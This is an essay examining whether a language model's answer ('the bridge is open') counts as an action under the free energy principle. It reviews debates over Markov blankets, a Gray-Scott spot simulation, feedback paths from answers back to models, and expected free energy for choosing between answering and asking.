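A researcher draws the boundary before applying the equations, and that boundary determines whether the answer "the bridge is open" is active, sensory or internal. Some critics of the free energy principle doubt that the equations can settle whether the model acts, since the labels may only reflect what the researcher assumed.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) distinguish two things that researchers call a Markov blanket. They call the first a Pearl blanket, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced it in 1988 to identify which variables a statistician can ignore in a diagram of how variables influence each other. The second, a Friston blanket, would be a real boundary between a system and its surroundings, like a cell's membrane. They compare Pearl blankets to the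 contour lines on a map and Friston blankets to the mountains and rivers. They argue that much of the active inference literature moves from Pearl blankets to Friston blankets without defending the step.

If the answer's blanket is a Pearl blanket, calling the answer an active state describes a diagram of the conversation. It would be a claim about the model's own boundary only if the blanket were a Friston blanket.

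### Choices behind a blanket

Bruineberg and colleagues trace the second use largely to a simulation Friston published in 2013. Particles moved through a fluid and influenced their near neighbours until they formed a clump. Friston took the eight most densely connected particles as internal states. The blanket consisted of the particles that influenced those eight, the particles the eight influenced, and any other particles that directly influenced that second group. On a plot, the blanket surrounded the eight like a membrane.

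The result depended on choices that the simulated fluid didn't determine. Friston counted electrochemical influences but ignored mechanical ones, and he started with eight particles when he could have used more or fewer. In a later paper, he and his colleagues wrote that there is "no pretense that there is any unique particular partition".

The rule about other direct causes can also put odd things in a blanket. When a doctor tests the knee-jerk reflex, the hammer sets off nerve cells in the spine that a command from the patient's brain could also set off, so the hammer falls within the blanket of that command. This is harmless as a statistical fact, but hardly anyone would accept the hammer as part of the patient's boundary.

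Something similar happens with a language model. Each token has two direct causes, the probabilities that the network computes and the random number that the software uses to draw from them. Pearl's rule puts the random number in the blanket of the network's computation, although it may come from a general-purpose routine unrelated to language. The four equations avoid this by including the draw as noise, and the token is then an active state. If a researcher instead lists the random number as an external state, the token no longer meets the definition because an external state directly influences it, even though the software runs identically.

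Once someone has fixed the boundary and the list of variables, the software determines whether the traveller can change the text as it comes out, so the classification isn't a matter of taste. Similarly, an object has a velocity only relative to something else, but people can still be wrong about what that velocity is. The criticism is a stronger objection to claims about agency, because whether the model is an agent shouldn't depend on which variables an observer chose to list.

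### Realists and instrumentalists

Bruineberg and colleagues describe three positions a defender could take. A literalist holds that the world is itself a network of such variables. A realist holds that the diagrams represent real boundaries, and so needs a principled reason to prefer one diagram to another. An instrumentalist treats the diagrams only as useful models. Bruineberg and colleagues find instrumentalism the least problematic position but also the least interesting. An instrumentalist can call the answer an active state whenever that helps describe a conversation, without implying that the model really acts.

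The journal published *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* with 35 commentaries. In one of them, *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) argued that Pearl and Friston blankets are one mathematical object in two settings, not two kinds of blanket. He compared them to the number 1, which is the same number among the whole numbers, where nothing lies between it and 2, and among the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do. He also accepted instrumentalism, describing the free energy principle as physics rather than metaphysics and its blankets as scientific models of boundaries.

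Other papers claim more for blankets. *Multiscale integration* presents the blanket as a principled account of what is and isn't a system. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* treats a system's existence as depending on its blanket, but also calls the placement of the blanket's boundaries "essentially relative and variable". If the placement is relative, a blanket around a language model is weak evidence that the model is the kind of unit that could be an agent.

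The philosopher Mark Sprevak, in another commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' article, defended realism about agents' boundaries while denying that there is a single correct one. A person, a nation and a cell can each count as an agent, and their boundaries nest and overlap, so we must specify which kind of agent we mean before asking where it ends. He compared an agent's boundary to a person's average coffee consumption, which is a fact about the person even though the figure depends on how we quantify the drinking.

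Sprevak's reply shows that a boundary can be real even though finding it takes assumptions. But if we must first know what kind of agent to look for, a blanket can help us locate an agent but cannot show that there is one. For the text-only model, people disagree about whether there is an agent to locate.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) argues that there is a range of positions between instrumentalism and realism, because a model's mathematical constraints can help explain a system. *There is no “inference within a model”* is more sceptical than Bruineberg and colleagues, arguing that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling whether the mind extends beyond the head.

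### A description that fits too much

Another complaint is that the description is too easy to apply. Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Markov Blanket Trick* that the free energy principle is just a way of extending Bayesian inference to every domain by putting a Markov blanket around things. They add that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. The bridge example partly supports the complaint. The analysis began with one variable for input and another for output, so someone had already decided that text is how the model affects the world.

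*One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that the argument of Raja and colleagues is valid but has a flawed premise, and that more recent work on the principle answers their concerns. Still, Bruineberg and colleagues report that Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg showed in 2020 that one can describe even an engine and its Watt governor as performing active inference. A Watt governor is a pair of spinning weights that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and so reduce its steam supply. Baltieri and colleagues used the example to ask what anyone gains from such a description.

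In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston points out that the theory's founding papers are full of phrases such as "as if" and "appears to". By these he means a mathematical equivalence that allows more than one interpretation. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, and that description is exact at that scale. Someone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. He holds that inference can likewise be an exact description of the activity of large groups of neurons, at a suitable scale.

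If the same equivalence held for a language model, we could say that the network behaves as if it believed the bridge to be open. Friston's essay is about brains, so the claim about language models would need its own derivation. And we can't tell which things are agents from an exact description at one scale, just as we can't tell what the moon is made of from its orbit. Someone who thinks that being an agent is just behaving in a certain way could accept the "as if" description as enough, but would then have to explain why the governor isn't an agent too.

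In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) apply the worry to language models. Both work with the Active Inference Institute, but they argue that words such as "belief" and "planning" add no mathematical detail to an account of a network's arithmetic and can hide how the network works. This doesn't show that language models have no beliefs, since a chemist can also describe neurons without mentioning beliefs, and that doesn't show that people have none.

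### How many systems have a blanket

Blankets in the strict sense may also be too rare. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues studied weakly connected linear systems in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) and found that blankets did not arise in general. They required sparse connections, meaning that most parts do not directly influence one another. This is compatible with the complaint that blankets are too common, because almost anything with an edge has a blanket in a loose sense, but far fewer systems have an inside and an outside that are statistically independent given the boundary.

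*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines two standard models of out-of-equilibrium systems. In Pearl's original diagrams, influences never form a loop, and one can identify a blanket directly from the connections. This isn't generally possible for a system that acts on its surroundings and is affected by them in return.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that Aguilera and colleagues' derivations are largely correct but denies that they are fatal to the theory. He conjectures that a version based on paths, rather than on states at one moment, applies much more widely. *On Bayesian mechanics* goes further and argues that essentially all physical systems have blankets. For a broad class of sparsely connected random systems, the probability that at least an approximate blanket exists approaches one as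 the system grows.

Aguilera and colleagues' criticism doesn't remove the blanket in the bridge example. A conversation is nowhere near a steady state, but the independence in the example was over whole histories, and it held because the software lets the two sides influence each other only through text. Their mathematics matters more for the claim that the activations amount to beliefs about the traveller or the bridge.

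The defence that nearly every large system has a Markov blanket also makes blankets less useful for identifying agents, because having one wouldn't distinguish the language model from the weather.

### A test on self-replicating spots

*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, October 2026) reports a direct test of the blanket condition. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals spreading over a surface. One is a fuel that flows in steadily, and the other uses the fuel to make more of itself while decaying. At suitable rates, the second chemical forms round spots that grow, divide, compete for fuel and die. Pearson reasoned that if any simple system has Markov blankets, these spots should.

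He simulated the chemicals on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points, where a typical spot had a radius of about 21 points. For each spot he measured the following:

- The internal state was the average concentration of the second chemical in the spot's core.
- The external state was its average concentration in a ring 24 points wide just outside the spot.
- The blanket was the net flow of each chemical across the spot's edge.

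If the flow is a blanket, knowing the core should not help predict the ring among spots with the same flow. One long run produced 96,315 snapshots of spots, and Pearson checked the results against 2,500 shorter runs.

The spots met two other conditions reasonably well. Under the theory, a boundary should change slowly, and the spots typically moved about 3 percent of their radius in the time the background chemistry takes to settle. Exchange across the boundary should also be directed, and fuel always flowed in while the other chemical always flowed out. Pearson gave the second result little weight because it follows almost automatically from how he identified spots.

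The independence condition failed. The correlation between core and ring was −0.240 before he took the flow into account and −0.190 afterwards, so the flow removed only about 38 percent of the shared variance. A measure that also detects nonlinear relationships showed that conditioning on the supposed blanket made the inside and the outside more dependent on each other, with the information shared by core and ring rising from 0.075 nats to 0.130 nats given the flow (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

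Pearson explains that the flow depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides. Someone who knows that the difference is 3 and learns that the inside is at 5 can work out that the outside is at 2. Statisticians call a joint effect like this flow a collider. The answer that the traveller could rewrite was also a collider, because both the network and the traveller influenced the text in the window.

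The choice of blanket made a large difference. When Pearson used the concentrations at the edge instead of the flow, the dependence fell by about a fifth. With the flow alone, the core shared 0.173 nats with the region just beyond the edge. When the blanket was a band of the surrounding chemicals 24 points wide, the core shared at most 0.005 nats with the region beyond the band. But patches of the same size that contained no spot also passed, with a band of only 16 points. Most of the separation was therefore a property of the chemical field rather than of individual spots.

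Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. It rose before they divided and fell afterwards, as he had hoped. He still didn't count this as evidence of inference, because he could have calculated the same quantity whether or not the spots inferred anything.

The test used averages taken at a single moment in a simulation without random noise, whereas Friston's construction assumes noise and its path-based version concerns whole histories. It also covered only one chemical model at one setting. Still, it shows that something can look like an individual, keep a recognisable boundary and reproduce even when the most obvious boundary variables don't form a blanket.

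### The same test on a model and its reader

Anyone repeating this test with a language model would have to choose the variables before seeing the results, since trying different Markov blankets until one works would prove little. The external states could be the reader's behaviour, such as whether they cross. The blanket should include the whole conversation, because a single token would leave the internal and external states strongly correlated. The internal states are harder to test because the text determines the model's activations, so the model would pass automatically.

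A model that writes private reasoning before it answers would allow a better test. Researchers could collect many runs in which the same question led to the same answer through different reasoning. They could then show the answer from each run to a different, randomly chosen reader and check whether the private reasoning predicted which readers crossed.

With the invented numbers in the bridge example, the computation and the crossing share 0.28 bits of information overall, and none once the answer is known. A real experiment might find that they still share some information given the answer. For instance, longer reasoning can delay the answer, and readers might trust a slow answer differently from a quick one. The delay would then be a second channel between the model and the reader, and it would belong in the blanket with the text.

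The researchers would also need to decide how much remaining dependence to tolerate. *Oscillatory dynamics as the coordination layer of the organism* describes a blanket as valid if its independence holds within measurement tolerance. Sample size is also a problem, because Pearson based each main estimate on 8,000 spots and only two blanket variables, and such estimates become much less reliable as variables are added. If many readers were shown identical text, the researchers would not have to correct for differences in wording.

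The counterpart to Pearson's empty patches could be a program that only looks up the model's sentences and shows them to some of the readers. If its delays matched the model's, the program should pass the test too. Passing would therefore not be evidence of agency, though the test could still reveal a hidden channel between the model and the reader.

### Three candidate boundaries

Defenders can reply that drawing a boundary isn't arbitrary if some boundaries predict better than others. Ramstead notes that scientists can compare models of a boundary by their Bayesian model evidence, which rises with accurate prediction and falls with needless complexity. *Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference* describes how some realists go further and argue that if a model predicts successfully, its properties should really be present in the system.

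For a text-only model, the boundary could enclose the network alone, the network with its context window and the software that draws tokens, or the whole deployed service. Suppose the model reasons privately before answering, and the provider uses a filter that can withhold answers. If the random draw counts as a separate step, the classification is as follows:

| Boundary around | Private reasoning in the window | Filter | Active state |
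|---|---|---|---|
| the network | sensory | external | the token probabilities |
| the network and its context window | internal | external | the answer the software draws |
| the deployed service | internal | internal | the text on the traveller's screen |

Each boundary creates a problem. If it encloses only the network, "the bridge is open" isn't an active state, because software outside the network samples the words. If it also encloses the context window, a user who rewrites an earlier answer changes an internal state directly, which is impossible under the equations. A boundary around the service is harder to draw, because the service might or might not include the staff who write the model's instructions.

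The boundaries also differ in how many systems they pick out. One network can serve thousands of conversations, each with its own context window. If the traveller asks for a second answer to the same question, the conversation splits into two with a shared past. Biehl raises a related problem about Friston's 2013 simulation, where the blanket picks out an entity at one moment but doesn't always determine which later entity is the same one. He compares this to gliders, small patterns that move across the grid in the Game of Life. When two gliders collide, methods that examine one moment at a time can't determine whether a glider that emerges is one of the originals.

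To test whether we can choose between these boundaries by how well they predict, suppose the filter withholds one answer in five at random and shows an apology instead. A traveller who sees the apology tosses a coin. With the other numbers as before, the answer the software draws gives 0.23 bits of information about the crossing and the text on the screen gives 0.34, so the boundary around the service is better for predicting the traveller. If the software keeps withheld answers in the context window, an engineer predicting the network's next token would do better with the drawn answer, because the screen doesn't show the withheld ones.

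The best boundary therefore depends on what one wants to predict. Bruineberg and colleagues make a similar point about brain research, where scans that measure whole regions can't support a model of individual neurons firing. This doesn't make the choice arbitrary, because once someone has decided what to predict, the evidence can favour one boundary over another. But predictive success can't show that the boundary encloses an agent, since one could choose a boundary for a thermometer in the same way.

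*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* defines a type of object by the statistics of its blanket over time in a particular environment. Under this definition, a network and a program with stored answers would be the same type if their exchanges with travellers had the same statistics. That could be a sensible way to classify objects by their behaviour, but it leaves out how the answers came about, which many people think matters for agency.

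### Agency before blankets

*A Matter of Time* accepts that blankets and active inference are useful but treats them as derived modelling tools. Pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all fit similar statistical descriptions. The paper's theory of agency starts from how a system maintains itself. A cell's working parts wear out at different rates, and the cell keeps rebuilding them using other parts that also wear out. This makes the cell autonomous, but in this theory an agent must also anticipate possible futures and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly.

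By this standard, the network is a poor candidate for agency. Its answers may describe possible futures, but they do nothing to maintain the network. Counting the context window as part of the system makes the case slightly stronger, because each answer becomes part of the conditions for the next one. But the window is only a record of the conversation, and the conversation doesn't repair or replace the machinery that processes that record.

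The service comes closer to being an agent if its boundary includes the provider's staff and income. Its answers earn money that pays for electricity, repairs and new models, and the staff plan ahead to keep it running. But then the obvious candidate for an agent is the company, with the text-only model as one of its parts.

*A Matter of Time* doesn't rule out artificial agents in principle. It distinguishes a tool's purpose, which a user or designer assigns, from an organism's, which comes from the organism's own upkeep, but it doesn't treat this distinction as enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. It proposes looking for several measurable signs, including anticipation and the rebuilding of a system's own constraints. Finding them would require studying how the system works and what keeps it going, which the labels "sensory" and "active" don't describe.

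## Whether an answer's effects must return to the model

A traveller who reads a model's answer, "the bridge is open", and crosses will rarely tell the model so. The answer is still an active state, because the definition does not require feedback. But active inference is also a theory of why systems act, and feedback matters to that theory. In Kenny's account, a biological agent predicts its future sensations, much as a language model predicts text, and acts to make those predictions come true.

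In the example of the hand and the cup, closing the hand lowered free energy from 2.70 to 0.35 because the brain then sensed pressure. If the hand is numb and always signals "no pressure", closing it leaves free energy at 2.70. The muscles are still active states and the hand still closes round the cup, but the movement no longer removes any prediction error. The dispute about feedback concerns how closely a question-answering model resembles a person with a numb hand.

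### Two readings of the loop

Kulveit and colleagues think the main remaining difference between language models and active inference systems is that the models mostly can't perceive what their actions have done, so the loop from action through the world and back to perception is open, or at best very slow. They recognise some minimal versions of a closed loop, such as learning within a conversation, live web search and training on human ratings. But none of these carries the effects of a released model's answers into later training. The loop would close in their sense only if those effects shaped a later model that was similar enough to the earlier one to identify itself with it.

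A commenter on the forum post that preceded their paper argued that the loop is already closed. In this view, the model both observes and acts on its context window, and its environment is whatever else writes there, such as the traveller. The model's probabilities serve as its preferences. A model that gives a high probability to "the mat" after "The cat sat on" in effect prefers to observe those words, and it makes sure it observes them by writing them.

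Filan put a similar objection to Kulveit, who largely accepted it. Kulveit agreed that the loop closes while the model is running, but compared this to a short-term memory that is never stored, since by default the conversation doesn't change the weights. Most of what a model learns comes from the first stage of training, which has no such loop. He guessed that a system trained mainly by perceiving will find it hard to acquire a deep model of cause and effect later, but called this very speculative.

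The two readings therefore agree on most of the facts but differ about which loop counts. The commenter conceded that the short loop is unusual, because a language model writes directly into what it observes. De Vries puts the world between an agent's actuators and its sensors, but nothing in the world lies between the token "open" and its copy in the context window. From that copy, the model can learn what it wrote but nothing about the bridge or the traveller. When the model asks a clarifying question, by contrast, the reply comes from somebody else.

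### Steering back after a disturbance

The commenter's main example is a model trained to write histories of human tool use. While it writes, an outside process occasionally inserts improbable tokens. The model takes these as input, and its next tokens lead the text back towards something it assigns a high probability. If the insertions follow a pattern, the model can adapt to them. For instance, if the process keeps inserting words about bronze, the model moves on to the Bronze Age, where such words are more likely. This is similar to how a person shivers when the temperature drops and puts on a coat if the cold persists.

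In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this one. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a maths problem. Another model then inserted a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point or a division in place of a multiplication, and the original model continued as though it had written the whole text. In one case, the altered text gave an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay. Llama 3.3 70B calculated the wage at that rate, then wrote that the problem specified 1.2 times and recalculated it.

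The models varied widely in how often they recovered. On a set of school-level word problems, the reasoning model R1 solved 96.4 percent without tampering and 89.3 percent with it. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4 to 43.1 percent, and the much smaller Command R7B fell from 88.0 to 10.8 percent. Silver and colleagues warn that models may spot errors inserted by another model more easily than their own.

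The results confirm that models can respond to a disturbance in their text, as the example assumes. They show less clearly whether models steer back towards probable text, because the researchers scored only the final answer. A model can return to probable text and still get the answer wrong, since a solution that carries a wrong number through to a wrong total may also be quite probable, given that number.

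### Mistaking an answer for evidence

A model that reads its own output can draw a false conclusion from it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Now the model has to choose without being told. Each box is equally likely, so it picks box 1 at random. In the records, though, whoever opened box 1 found the prize there. If the model treats its own choice like the expert's, Bayes' rule gives:

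P(prize in 1 | chose 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The model is now certain of something it guessed a moment ago. The mistake is to treat the choice as a clue to where the prize is, when the model made it without that information. The remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention, written do(chose 1), which removes the probability of the choice from the calculation:

P(prize in 1 | do(chose 1)) = ½

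The same thing can happen at the bridge. Suppose this time that the bridge is open with probability 0.6, and that the model learned from the reports of bridge keepers, who are right 90 percent of the time. The model has no current information and happens to write "open". If it then reads that word as a keeper's report, its probability that the bridge is open rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04) = 0.93. If it treats the word as an intervention instead, the probability stays at 0.6.

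Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambler choosing among five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the rest. The gambler imitated an expert who usually played the best machine. When it treated its past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs shown it settled on a wrong machine. When it treated them as interventions, it explored more and found the best machine in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but their results agree with the calculation.

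The error shrinks when the model has good information from elsewhere. If the traveller has pasted in this morning's official notice, the model's own "open" adds almost nothing, and both calculations give nearly the same result. Ortega and colleagues compare the remedy to the efference copy, a copy of each motor command that the brain sends to its sensory areas to distinguish the body's own movements from outside events.

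This argument supports part of each reading of the loop. The delusion can arise only if the model's output returns as input, so some loop is closed. But Ortega and colleagues conclude that a system can learn about the world only from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves, so a loop that returns only the answer's text gives the model nothing to learn from.

### Whether models recognise their own text

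Several experiments show that a model's own mistakes can lead it to make more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors these answers contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect.

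Reasoning doesn't always protect a model from errors in its context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that in the Game of 24, a puzzle of combining four numbers to make 24, a wrong draft in the context could impair a model's solution even after the model had judged the draft incorrect. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than when it started afresh, while Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better.

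These errors might be just as harmful if they came from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests this by presenting errors either as part of the model's own output or as outside text. Most models corrected their own errors less often than outside ones. On one set of maths problems, errors in outside text prompted 179.5 percent more correction phrases than errors in the model's own output. The models therefore did treat the two kinds of text differently, but they were less critical of their own, whereas an efference copy should stop a system from taking its own output as independent evidence.

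*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) looked for signs in models' probabilities that they recognize their own answers. It measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. Five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by themselves and some by the other four. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This difference was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in a version of Llama that had completed only the first stage of training, on existing text.

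They also inserted the opening of an answer, such as "Haggis is", after a request to pick any food. When asked, Llama 3.1 70B could often report that someone else had supplied those words. When they replaced the model's stored results for the request with results from a request about haggis, the model mostly stopped reporting this. It was apparently comparing the opening with what it had been about to write. This comparison is closer to an efference copy than anything in the entropy results, although it took place only when the model was about to report on it.

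In one family of models, some recognition appeared after training on fixed example answers, before any training on the model's own output, so it doesn't require experience of a closed loop. Kulveit and colleagues had predicted that tighter feedback would make models more self-aware, and this could still be true of richer kinds of self-awareness. But a model can recognise its own text without discounting it as evidence. If it grows more confident when it reads its own words, it could be avoiding the delusion or reinforcing it, and entropy alone doesn't show which. G. and Lindsey also used simple prompts and models well behind the best available in 2026.

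### Strange particles

In the "strange" particles that Friston and colleagues associate with agency, active states affect internal states only through the senses. The equation for internal states therefore omits active states, dμ/dt = f_μ(s, μ), and the internal states encode a belief about the particle's own actions as well as about the outside world. The researchers' example is a fish that doesn't know it is swimming after food. It believes that it moves through the water in a way that happens to bring food to its mouth, and its muscles make the belief come true. A language model fits the equation if one distinguishes the emitted token from its copy in the context window, because only the copy affects later activations. The definition also requires random fluctuations to be negligible, which holds if the software always takes the most probable token but not if it draws tokens at random.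 The activations would also have to encode a belief about the model's own actions. The window already shows which words appeared, so the model would mainly have to infer who wrote them, and the recognition experiments suggest that large models can partly do this. None of these conditions requires the model to receive information about what happened to the traveller.

### Return paths from fastest to slowest

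An answer, or news of its effects, can return to a model by at least five paths. The delays below are rough.

| Return path | Delay | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own tokens | less than a second | the current context window |
| The user's next message | seconds to days | the current context window |
| Stored memory | days to months | the context window of later conversations |
| Training on conversations | months | the weights of a later model |
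| Web text | months to years | the weights of later models, including other companies' |

In every answer longer than one token, the model receives its own earlier tokens as input, and the experiments on inserted errors show that these tokens affect what follows. This input contains the answer so far but not the answer's effects.

An answer's effects can return to the model fastest through the user's next message. In the experiments on political opinion, conversation was more persuasive than a single written message. This fits the idea that models use what people write back, although conversations also differ from single messages in other ways. The traveller may also reply without mentioning the bridge, which closes the loop but gives the model no information about the crossing.

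Some chat services save notes from one conversation and place them in the context window of later ones. If the traveller complains in March that the bridge was closed, the context window may include a note of the complaint when they ask again in June. The weights haven't changed, and the note can influence only conversations with that user. This is still a return path through the world, because the traveller had to go to the bridge before they could report that it was closed.

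Training on conversations changes the model's weights, so it comes closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. The setting is on by default for personal accounts and off for business customers and for developers who use the models in their own software, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has had a similar policy since September 2025, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). It may train on users' chats unless they turn the setting off, whereas before they had to turn it on.

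These policies show that the path exists for many conversations, but not how much any one conversation changes a model. The exchange about the bridge would be a tiny part of the data. Most conversations also end before the user uses the answer, so the record contains the advice but not the outcome.

Web text is the slowest path. Someone may publish the model's answer, or write about what happened at the bridge, and a later model may train on the page. Kulveit told Filan that models from other companies often identified themselves as ChatGPT, which he attributed to the many ChatGPT conversations on the web. His observation was informal, but it suggests that text about one model can affect what later models write about themselves. A phrase that readers pick up from a model and use in their own writing could return the same way, but it would be harder to trace because it would appear under a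 person's name.

Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's output joins the web text it later learns from, retraining on that text will only confirm its biases. A thousand pages that repeat the model's guess that "the bridge is open" add no information about the bridge, whereas one traveller's account of a locked gate does.

It is also unclear what receives the feedback on the two slowest paths. The weights are part of the rule by which internal states change, so training changes that rule. The model that answered the traveller gets no new sensory state from training, and its successor behaves differently. Over a long enough period, one can treat the weights as slowly changing states of a single system, which fits active inference because learning is often described there as slow inference. This is why Kulveit and colleagues require successive models to resemble each other. If a competitor's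 model learns from the traveller's web page, the effects reach a different model from the one that gave the answer.

### A report and an erased exchange

Suppose the traveller does write back, "There's a barrier across the road." Keeping the invented numbers used for the keepers, suppose also that a traveller sends this message with probability 0.1 if the bridge is open and 0.8 if it is closed. A model that treats its earlier "open" as an intervention should lower its probability that the bridge is open from 0.6 to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.32) = 0.16. A model that treats its own answer as a keeper's report starts from 0.93 and lowers it only to 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.032) = 0.63. Both models have received the effect of the answer, but the second still gives the bridge a better than even chance of being open and may send the traveller back to try again.

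Now suppose the traveller asks once, reads the answer, leaves and deletes the conversation. Anthropic's policy is not to use deleted conversations for future training, so under that policy the answer doesn't return to the model through training. It doesn't return by the faster routes either, because there is no saved note or further message. Each token of the answer still returned as input for the next while the model was writing. After that, the answer's effects can return only through the traveller's memory. The traveller might describe the crossing online, and that description might reach a later model.

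The answer's outward influence is the same whether or not anyone reports back. With the original numbers for the bridge, the answer provides 0.39 bits of information about the crossing. If every traveller truthfully reports whether they crossed, all 0.39 bits return to the model. If only a random tenth of them report, about 0.04 bits return. If the exchange is erased, no information returns.

If every single act required a return path, the same words, read by the same traveller, would oddly be an action only if the traveller later wrote back. Writing a will is plainly an action, even though the person who writes it never finds out what the heirs do with the money.

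The requirement that an answer's effects return to the model is more plausible if it applies to systems rather than to single acts. The person writing the will can see the pen move and has spent a lifetime learning what their words lead other people to do. A model trained only on existing text has no such history. A model trained on ratings has a limited one, since people's reactions to its answers changed its weights, but the raters recorded which answers they preferred, not whether any traveller got across. By this standard, the answer in the erased exchange is as much an action as the answer in the reported one, because the same model, with the same history, produced both.

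## Whether answers must be chosen for their effects

A model's answer can lead a traveller to cross a bridge, and the traveller can report the crossing, even if the model didn't choose the answer for that effect. Similarly, someone who coughs in a library might hear the people nearby move to other tables, without having coughed to make them move. If they see that it works, they might cough for that reason next time.

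The definition of an active state does not include selection, so people who require answers to be chosen for their effects are adding a condition to it. Active inference does have a rule for making such choices, based on expected free energy, which guided the simulated bacterium.

### Two replies to one question

Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, apply expected free energy to AI systems that must decide whether to answer a request or ask about it first. For a candidate reply a, the score is the expected cost minus the expected gain in information:

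G(a) = E[−ln p*(o)] − E[D[q(h | o, a) ‖ q(h)]]

Here o is what the system observes next, such as the traveller's next message, and E is an average over the messages the system expects after reply a. The distribution p* gives higher probability to messages the system prefers, so −ln p*(o) is lower for those messages. The second term measures how far the message would shift the system's belief q about a hidden state h. As before, the system chooses the reply with the lowest G. Some papers divide G into "risk" and "ambiguity" instead, but *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) derives both forms and finds that they agree.

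Suppose a town has an old bridge, which is closed, and a new one, which is open. A traveller asks, "Is the bridge open?" The model has accurate information about both bridges and gives a probability of 0.6 that the traveller means the new one. It could describe both bridges, but to keep the example small, suppose it replies either "The bridge is open" or "Which bridge?" If it says the bridge is open, half of the travellers who meant the old one write back to complain, and everyone else stays silent. If it asks which bridge, the traveller names the one they meant.

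Let p* be 0.40 for silence, 0.01 for a complaint and 0.295 for each bridge's name. A direct answer leads to a complaint with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so its expected surprisal is 0.8 × (−ln 0.40) + 0.2 × (−ln 0.01) = 1.65. The table also gives the scores when the model's probability that the traveller means the new bridge is 0.95.

| Probability of the new bridge | Reply | Expected cost | Information gain | G |
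|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | "The bridge is open" | 1.65 | 0.22 | 1.43 |
| 0.60 | "Which bridge?" | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | "The bridge is open" | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | "Which bridge?" | 1.22 | 0.20 | 1.02 |

The model produces a question when it is uncertain and an answer when it is nearly certain. In both cases, it selects the reply based on the reply's predicted effects.

Expected free energy counts only the effects that the model expects to observe. If the model expects that a traveller it sends to a closed bridge will never write back to complain, the wasted walk doesn't affect the answer's score. A system that chooses answers by expected free energy therefore has to expect some of their effects to reach it, though it could choose by another rule that doesn't require this.

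Dutta and colleagues also give such a rule, which compares the expected loss from answering now with the expected loss from answering after a question. Suppose a wrong answer delays the traveller by 60 minutes and a question delays them by one. With a probability of 0.6 for the new bridge, answering directly loses 0.4 × 60 = 24 minutes on average, so the model should ask. At 0.95 it loses 3 minutes, so the model should still ask, although expected free energy favoured the direct answer. If both bridges were open, the question would have no value under this rule, because the reply couldn't change the answer. Expected free energy would still include 0.67 nats of information gain for the question at a probability of 0.6.

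### Choosing and appearing to choose

A system can fit this description without calculating the quantities in it. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the free energy principle as accounting for living systems "as if" expected free energy were their planning cost. Friston and colleagues derive the same two terms for particles whose random fluctuations are negligible, and conclude that such particles appear to minimise expected cost and maximise expected information gain. So even if a language model fits this description, that wouldn't show that it compared possible replies.

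Programmers have written this comparison into the code of some systems. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes a dialogue system that scores each candidate action by its expected free energy, to reduce uncertainty about the user and steer the conversation towards preferred states. If that system asked "Which bridge?", it would literally have chosen the question for its expected effects.

An ordinary language model has no such code, but training might have produced something similar inside the network. To show this, researchers would have to find activations that encode, before the model commits to a reply, what the traveller is likely to do after each candidate. They could then alter those activations to predict that the traveller would ignore a question, and check whether the model switched from asking to answering. If the reply didn't change, the prediction wasn't guiding the choice.

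Good questions alone are weaker evidence. Dutta and colleagues tested seven models on a version of Twenty Questions in which the model identifies a hidden item from a table of attributes. They compared the number of questions each model asked with the number an optimal strategy needs. In this game, the most informative question has the lowest expected free energy, and it is often the one that splits the remaining items most evenly. A model could ask that question because it calculated the information gain or because it learned a habit of splitting groups in half.

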